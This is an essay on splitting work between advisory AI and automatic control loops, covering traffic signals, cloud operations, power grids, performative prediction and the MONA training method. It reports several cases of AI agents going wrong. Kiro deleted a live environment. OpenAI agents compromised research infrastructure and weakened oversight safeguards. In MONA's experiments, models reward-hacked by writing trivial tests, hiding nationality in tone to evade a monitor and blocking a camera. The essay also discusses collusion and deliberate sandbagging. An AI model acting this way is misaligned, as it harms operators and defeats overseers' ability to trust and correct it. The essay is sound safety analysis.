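City engineers already use AI that only gives advice. Google's Green Light, announced in 2023, uses driving data from Google Maps to work out how traffic moves through a junction and recommends changes to the signal timing. For example, it might suggest a different delay between the green lights at neighbouring junctions so that fewer drivers stop twice. A city engineer accepts or rejects each suggestion and enters the accepted ones with the city's usual tools. Google later reports what happened to the traffic.

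When the system covered 70 junctions in 12 cities, Google's early estimate was that it reduced stops by up to 30% and emissions by up to 10% at those junctions. These figures describe the best results rather than the average, and Google was measuring its own product.

Adaptive signals change their own timing. In Surtrac, a system developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, each junction uses cameras or other detectors to plan its next few green periods. It sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading their way and revises its plan within seconds. In a 2012 pilot at nine junctions in Pittsburgh, the developers timed drives along several routes before and after the switch to Surtrac. Travel time fell by about 25% and waiting time by about 40%.

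The US Federal Highway Administration says adaptive signals improve travel time by more than 10% on average, and by 50% or more where the old timings were badly outdated. The largest gains therefore seem to come mostly from replacing a bad plan, and a good recommendation could capture much of them without automatic adaptation. Many cities revise their timings only every few years, so even monthly advice would be a big change.

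Engineers can't use advice to deal with a crash or the end of a football match, because the queue might be gone by the time they have read and approved a recommendation. How much a city would lose by taking only advice therefore depends on how much of its delay comes from outdated timings and how much from unusual days. The Green Light and Surtrac results don't settle this, because one set is in stops, the other is in travel time, and the junctions started with different timings. A trial that alternated fixed, advised and adaptive timings on the same streets would show how much is lost.

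Whichever method sets the timing, separate hardware in the signal cabinet switches the junction to flashing signals if it detects conflicting green lights. This should stop an engineer's typing error or a bad AI plan from sending two streams of traffic into each other.

### Cloud services that repair themselves

Cloud engineers have gone furthest in turning closed-loop work into a document. With a declarative system such as Kubernetes, an engineer writes down the desired state of a service, such as "five copies of this program, version 2.1", rather than the steps for starting it. Simple programs called controllers then repeatedly compare that description with what is running. If a server fails and two copies stop, a controller starts two more without anyone having to intervene.

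The description can also contain a rule. Kubernetes' standard autoscaler checks the load every 15 seconds by default and sets

number of copies = current copies × measured load / target load,

rounded up. If four copies are running at 90% of their processor allowance and the target is 60%, it asks for six. An engineer, or an AI, chooses the target once, and the formula follows demand all day.

This arrangement works well if AI is to be confined to deliverables. An AI can write the description, a colleague can read it and test it on a spare system, and the controllers do the fast work. But the controllers restore only what the description specifies. If version 2.1 has a bug that corrupts customers' orders, Kubernetes will keep five copies of it running until somebody changes the description. On-call engineers handle such repairs, which make up much of what benchmarks for operations agents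 test.

Automatic loops of this type can also fail without any AI. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), one program writes plans for the address records that direct customers to its database service, and several others apply them. In October 2025, by Amazon's account, one of the appliers ran unusually slowly. It checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but that check was out of date by the time it acted, because another applier had installed a newer plan. The slow applier overwrote the newer plan with its old one. A clean-up job then deleted the old plan as obsolete, which left the database service in Amazon's largest region with no addresses. The automation couldn't recover from that state, so engineers had to restore the records by hand while large parts of the internet were failing.

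### What operations agents may do without approval

AI agents now work on top of these controllers, and companies differ in how much they let the agents do. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud services, can be set either to propose an action and wait for approval or to act by itself. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic in which the company's AI model Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

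Asking the engineer at that point adds little delay if the rest of the job is slow, and the engineer then has a tested repair to judge. The delay is a bigger problem if customers are losing service every minute or the engineer is asleep.

Default limits on an agent's permissions work only if engineers keep them. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that an AWS service had gone down for 13 hours the previous December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. The agent had decided to delete and recreate its working environment. Amazon disputed that the AI was to blame, saying that Kiro requests authorisation by default, that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. The outage affected a cost-reporting service in one region of China. Amazon then required a second person to review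 access to live systems.

Both accounts of the cause may be right. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but an experienced engineer would probably have hesitated to do so to fix an ordinary problem. The practical lesson for splitting work is to require approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as deletion. An agent can reasonably restart a program on its own, because a restart is easy to undo.

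*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that runs its training environments, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with heavy restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Although the shutdown was deliberate, it belongs in any estimate of what agents cost to run. In October the company reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

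### OpenAI's figure for monitoring training runs

Like a plant, the training of a large AI model has to be monitored. A run can last for weeks on thousands of chips, and a failed machine or a corrupted batch of data can waste days of work if nobody notices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that its agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks in which researchers asked them to monitor such runs for problems. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimate covers 1 August to 18 October and counts only success without human intervention. The estimated rate was 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

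In the September report, OpenAI describes using an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that judges whether another agent did what the researcher had asked. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. The November figures come from an updated version of the method.

Leaving out uncertain cases can distort the success rate a lot. If researchers delegate 1,000 monitoring tasks and the classifier can't settle 300 of them, a 79% success rate on the other 700 means 553 clear successes. The true rate for all 1,000 could then be anywhere from 55% to 85%. OpenAI's actual proportion of uncertain cases may be much smaller.

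An agent's success rate on monitoring tasks also differs from the share of problems it catches. If 10 runs in 100 develop a fault and the classifier counts each fault-free run without an alarm as a success, an agent that never raises an alarm scores 90% and misses every fault. An agent that catches all ten faults but raises false alarms on 21 of the fault-free runs scores 79%. For a company with expensive training runs, the second agent is far more valuable. OpenAI would need to publish missed faults and false alarms separately for readers to judge the agents as monitors, preferably with how long the agent took to raise each alarm.

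Researchers also choose what to delegate. EconoTimes notes OpenAI's caution that changes in the mix of tasks may have affected how success rates moved over the year. The mix may also affect comparisons between kinds of work, since staff may hand over the monitoring of routine runs and keep the delicate ones. The 79% is good evidence that agents are useful at this job, but not that a company could leave them to do it unsupervised.

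OpenAI hasn't given agents the whole loop. According to the September report, people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. An agent that watches a training run and reports a fault delivers a diagnosis, though it must observe continuously to produce one. This division works if the fault wastes computing time slowly and somebody answers the alarm. A fault that ruins the run in minutes needs an automatic response, such as a program that saves the model's state regularly and stops the run when an error measure jumps.

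### A power grid as all the layers together

Power grids combine a written plan with loops that run at very different speeds. Generation has to match demand almost exactly at every moment. When demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below normal (60 hertz in North America). The timings below are typical of the large regional grids there.

| Layer | Update interval | What it sets | Who or what acts |
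|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead schedule | One day | Which power stations run, and their planned output each hour | Station owners, following the grid operator's schedule |
| Dispatch | Five minutes | The output of each running station | Software, with control-room staff supervising |
| Automatic generation control | A few seconds | Small corrections at selected stations | A central computer |
| Frequency response | Continuous | Extra output in proportion to the fall in frequency | A governor on each generator |

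The day-ahead schedule is a deliverable that people can inspect for hours before it takes effect. It has to come early because some stations need most of a day to start. The governor is at the other extreme. A common setting raises a generator's output by

extra output = capacity × (fall in frequency)/(3 hertz),

so a 500-megawatt generator adds 10 megawatts if the frequency drops by 0.06 hertz. It needs no forecast and no message from the control room.

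When a large power station fails without warning, governors across the grid respond within seconds and stop the frequency from falling further, but they leave it slightly low, just as the simple cruise control settled a little below its target speed. Automatic generation control brings the frequency back to 60 hertz over the next several minutes. Dispatch then replaces the emergency output with cheaper power from other stations, and the next day's schedule leaves out the failed station.

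An AI could write the day-ahead schedule without being involved in any of the faster loops, and operators would have time to check its work. Whoever writes the schedule couldn't have predicted the failure, but the schedule still affects how well the grid handles it. Governors can raise output only at stations already running with spare capacity, and the schedule determines how many of those there will be.

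## Whether the pieces of a split job still aim at outcomes

Whoever writes tomorrow's schedule for a power grid has seen how today's turned out. Each schedule is a deliverable, but a month of them is a closed loop that updates once a day. Hourly cooling advice works the same way. People who want to confine AI to deliverables usually want a chance to check the work, but they also hope that a system that only produces outputs will have no aim in the world, and so no reason to mislead people or resist correction. A system may still have such an aim if its successive deliverables steer a plant.

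### A loop made of deliverables

In the one-number model, suppose an AI reads the deviation x and recommends the action u = −a·x, and an operator always applies it. The plant then behaves as it would if the AI controlled it directly. Each recommendation is only a number on a screen, but applying them holds the room at its target and corrects every disturbance. The system made up of the AI, the operator and the plant therefore aims at the outcome, even if no single part does.

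Developers already build AI agents this way. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model by itself as open-loop, because it turns text into text and remembers nothing between calls. The surrounding software chooses what the model sees, carries out its commands and returns the results. If a person did that job instead, copying each command into a terminal, the agent would be slower but would still move the server towards the same state.

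The person makes a difference only by sometimes refusing or changing a command. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a system that can't act can still exert control through its recommendations, by shaping what people believe and which options they consider. People who rely heavily on such a system may also stop being effective controllers.

### Predictions that change what they predict

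Route-finding apps are Gwern's example of advice with this kind of influence. If an app predicts a jam on the motorway, some drivers take side roads, the jam shrinks and the prediction turns out wrong. Gwern also mentions Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes every journey longer because drivers who each choose their own best route slow each other down.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalize this mathematically in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually respond to such changes by retraining the model on the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues treat this retraining as a loop and ask where it settles.

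Two lines are enough for a traffic example. Suppose a motorway has a 30-minute delay when nobody forecasts one, and each minute of forecast delay persuades enough drivers to stay away to save half a minute:

delay = 30 − 0.5 × forecast

next forecast = delay.

The forecasts run 30, 15, 22.5, 18.75 and so on, settling at 20. A forecast of 20 minutes produces a delay of 20 minutes, so retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point. They prove that retraining converges on one if the data respond mildly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error has a suitable shape. Otherwise it may never settle. For example, if each forecast minute cut the delay by 1.2 minutes, the forecasts would swing more widely every time, like the overcorrecting controller in the one-number model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this research,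 describes a version of retraining that prevents large changes from one model to the next.

Nobody chose the 20-minute delay, and the forecaster was not rewarded for causing it. A loop can therefore produce a particular outcome even if no part of the loop aims at it.

Perdomo and colleagues also show what changes when the forecaster takes its own influence into account. In one of their examples, a forecast affects a biased coin. For instance, the coin might land heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, with each percentage point above that adding 0.2 points to the chance of heads. Repeated retraining then leads to forecasts of 70%, 74%, 74.8% and finally 75%, which matches the true chance. A forecaster that accounted for its influence would instead choose 83%, the forecast with the smallest average squared error. This overstates the true chance, which is now about 77%, but the error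 falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

Ordinary retraining doesn't reach the 83% forecast, because each round treats the latest data as fixed. A training method that accounted for the forecast's effect on the coin would reach it. So an aim that seems to concern only the output, such as accurate forecasting, can reward changing the world. But retraining that ignores the effect isn't always better. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which it settles on the model with the largest error of all.

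### What the training rewards

Whether one piece of a split job aims at an outcome depends largely on how its developers score it. Suppose an AI recommends a water temperature for a data centre every hour. The operator sees the same kind of number on the screen under each of these methods:

| How developers score the advice | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| An engineer judges each recommendation before anyone acts on it | Advice that looks sound to the engineer |
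| They retrain the AI on the energy reading for the hour after each recommendation | A low reading in that hour |
| They train it on the result of a whole month, so that it learns to plan across recommendations | Anything that improves the month's total, including advice that sets up a later gain |

Now suppose the developers score the month by its savings relative to the first week. Good settings cost $800 a day, but the AI recommends settings that cost $900 a day for the first week, then good settings for the other 23 days. The month shows savings of $2,300, even though the company spent $700 more than it needed to. Monthly scoring rewards this. Scoring each recommendation on the following hour's energy use doesn't, because the wasteful recommendations get bad scores and no credit for the later savings. An engineer judging the recommendations in advance would reward the wasteful ones only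 if the AI made them look sensible.

An AI scored hourly still aims at an outcome in the world, but only within that hour. Even such a short-term objective can be very useful. Luo and colleagues' cooling controller looked only 15 minutes ahead and used less energy than the rule-based one. Looking further ahead would probably help more in a plant that stores cold water overnight for the next afternoon.

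Developers can also reward long-term influence by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learning systems that could improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by learning readers' tastes or by driving away the readers who are hardest to predict. The incentive to drive readers away can stay hidden, meaning that the training method gives the system no way to respond to it.

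In one test, a learner played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lost it half a point in the current round and gained it a point in the next. The learning algorithm counted only the current round, so the learner should have learned never to cooperate, and learners trained with that algorithm alone hardly ever cooperated. The team then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better in later rounds, so they were copied, even though their own learning algorithm gave no credit for those later points.

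Even without a selection step, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. A cooperative move usually followed another one, so the algorithm attributed the benefit of the previous move to the current one.

Krueger and colleagues partly fixed the problem by moving the learners between copies of the game, so that when one learner gave up reward, another benefited. This worked well in the simple tests but not in a simulated news service, where selection had made readers' interests drift faster. The team designed that simulation so that recommendations would change readers, so it provides little evidence of how large the effect is in real services.

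A company could make the same mistake with deliverables. It might train 20 versions of its cooling adviser purely on engineers' judgements, try them at different sites and keep the versions whose sites had the lowest yearly bills. This would mostly select for good advice, but it would also favour any version whose advice happened to make the bills look lower than they should.

### Foresight from an overseer instead of from results

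A training method called MONA, from Google DeepMind, tries to keep long-term planning without rewarding long-term tricks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from ordinary reinforcement learning, which in effect scores an action by

score = reward now + expected later rewards.

MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", uses

score = reward now + overseer's approval.

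The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that ordinary training gives a system an incentive to control every later state and reward. MONA limits the incentive to the action's immediate result and the approval, so the system can still gain by misleading the overseer.

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. The rewards depended on whether the tests were correct and whether the program passed them. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting task, it tested a list that was already in order, so a program that returned the list unchanged would pass. The model trained with MONA got a lower reward but wrote better programs,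 as measured by tests not used in training.

Another experiment used invented loan applications. The model summarised each application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA scored about that. Ordinary training scored higher because the model learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones, which the monitor almost never penalised, and to decide by the tone.

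The summary and the decision were separate deliverables, and each looked acceptable by itself. Splitting the work did not remove the problem, because training rewarded the two steps together.

MONA also failed when the approval depended on results. In a variation of the loan task, the researchers approved a summary based on whether a fixed copy of the model then made the right decision from it. The model soon learned again to signal nationality through tone. A company that splits a job into pieces, then retrains the model on each piece according to how the whole job turned out, could bring back the same incentive.

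In a third experiment, a simulated agent had to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera first could score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original team's released data that the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After training with MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

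The overseer in those runs already knew the ideal behaviour. Heath replaced it with one that had learned from examples. Heath saw no cheating, but the best version did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work, so longer training might raise that figure a lot. The lack of cheating is weak evidence, because an agent that rarely finishes the task has little opportunity to cheat.

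MONA's main drawback is that it can't teach a plan whose value the overseer doesn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder. The drawback should be small in a plant where a good setting helps immediately, because MONA still uses the immediate reward. It would be larger where the benefit arrives weeks later for reasons no engineer expected. Nobody seems to have tested MONA on a physical plant, so there is no measurement of how much value it would preserve there.

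In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the AI systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring first. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) finds that modern agents often cheat, for example by hard-coding answers to the tests that check their work. This weakens the case for waiting to use MONA. But MONA prevents only tricks that take several steps, so it wouldn't stop an agent from hard-coding an answer, which takes one. It also can't remove aims that a model has picked up from other training.

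According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, companies increasingly train agents on the results of tasks with many steps. A company that uses such a model to write deliverables can't assume that the model aims only to produce the deliverable.

### Separate systems for proposing, choosing, acting and checking

Drexler accepts that AI systems will work together to achieve outcomes, and wants to organise them so that no single system controls the whole process. In his "open agency model", several AI models propose competing plans, and others criticise and compare them. People use these assessments to choose a plan. Separate systems then carry out limited tasks with budgets and deadlines, and independent monitors report the results so that the plan can be revised.

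This arrangement is a closed loop by design. In the 2026 essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares it to how institutions carry out large projects, such as sending spacecraft to the Moon. He agrees that a system persistently pursuing an unlimited goal would tend to seek resources and preserve itself, but argues that high capability doesn't require such goals. A component that has to finish a job on time and within budget doesn't need unlimited resources.

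Drexler recommends the open agency model for work that combines many skills over a long period, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He makes an exception for narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving and board games, where he thinks a single agent may be efficient and cause no problems. Presumably fast valve control would fall under the exception, and the open agency model would apply to planning next year's maintenance.

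The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to Drexler's earlier work in a 2019 critique, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. Ngo argues that many complex tasks don't divide into parts that people can specify. To write the critique, for example, Ngo had to hold an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and keep revising it, and couldn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Ngo adds that even if the pieces are harmless, something has to combine them, and an AI that manages other services over long projects may need its own long-term goals.

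Drexler's best reply is that the work can be divided without limiting the competence applied to each part, because a large, highly capable model could fill any of the roles. One model could understand the whole problem and write a complete plan, and another equally capable model could criticise it. This answers Ngo's writing example well.

The case for splitting a job is less convincing where understanding comes from acting. An on-call engineer learns about a fault by trying a repair and watching how the service responds. If one system proposes repairs and another carries them out, the first gets information about the results only through the second's reports. Ngo's objection is weaker for refineries and power grids, which engineers divided into layers long before modern AI.

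Drexler's reply also makes his safeguards harder to maintain. If copies of one model fill every role, the critic may miss the same mistakes as the planner, or the copies may cooperate against the people they work for. To counter collusion, Drexler proposes using competing systems with different training and limited communication. A data-centre owner would then need several different systems, and would have to avoid scoring them all on the same yearly bill, because a shared score would give them a common interest.

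Drexler leaves the manager's job of choosing plans to people. Ngo expects people to lose that job for the sake of efficiency, since a company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategy. The combined system might then get an unlimited goal, such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

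### Whether a thermostat has an aim that matters

Once handed over, a controller acts without anyone's approval, so it might seem the most agent-like piece of a split job. The rule u = −a·x responds to disturbances to hold a room's temperature. In a loose sense, it aims at an outcome in the world, since its purpose is to keep the room cool rather than to produce a well-written command.

That sense is too broad to help judge risk. Karnofsky, in a passage that Gwern quotes, points out that one can fit a utility function (a numerical score of what a system seems to prefer) to any set of actions. Even the bacterium *E. coli* runs a closed loop when it senses chemicals and swims towards higher concentrations.

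A better test is how the controller responds when its usual method stops working. If someone disconnects the cooling valve, the simple controller keeps sending commands to it. It won't find another valve, disable an alarm or persuade an operator to help. If someone holds its sensor under a cold tap, it stops cooling. It has one input, one output and no model of what else might change the temperature.

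Luo and colleagues' controller had more freedom. When a chiller's sensor read too high, the controller was retrained and then compensated by setting a higher target temperature. This was a new way to reach its goal, but it only involved adjusting the usual settings within fixed limits. A language model with broad access to the plant's network might find methods that engineers hadn't thought to rule out, such as changing those limits.

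Handing over a controller therefore reduces this risk only if the controller is simple. A company could install a large AI model that makes its own plans and call it a finished controller, but engineers couldn't check it the way they can check a one-line rule. A simple rule can still do harm, as the error in the Control-IQ insulin pump could have, but it won't behave well during a test in order to do something else afterwards.

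The AI that designs the rule may have aims beyond the rule's purpose. If developers reward it for each improvement over its previous design, it could gain by holding back a good idea for the next version, even though every rule it delivered would be a simple formula that passed its tests.
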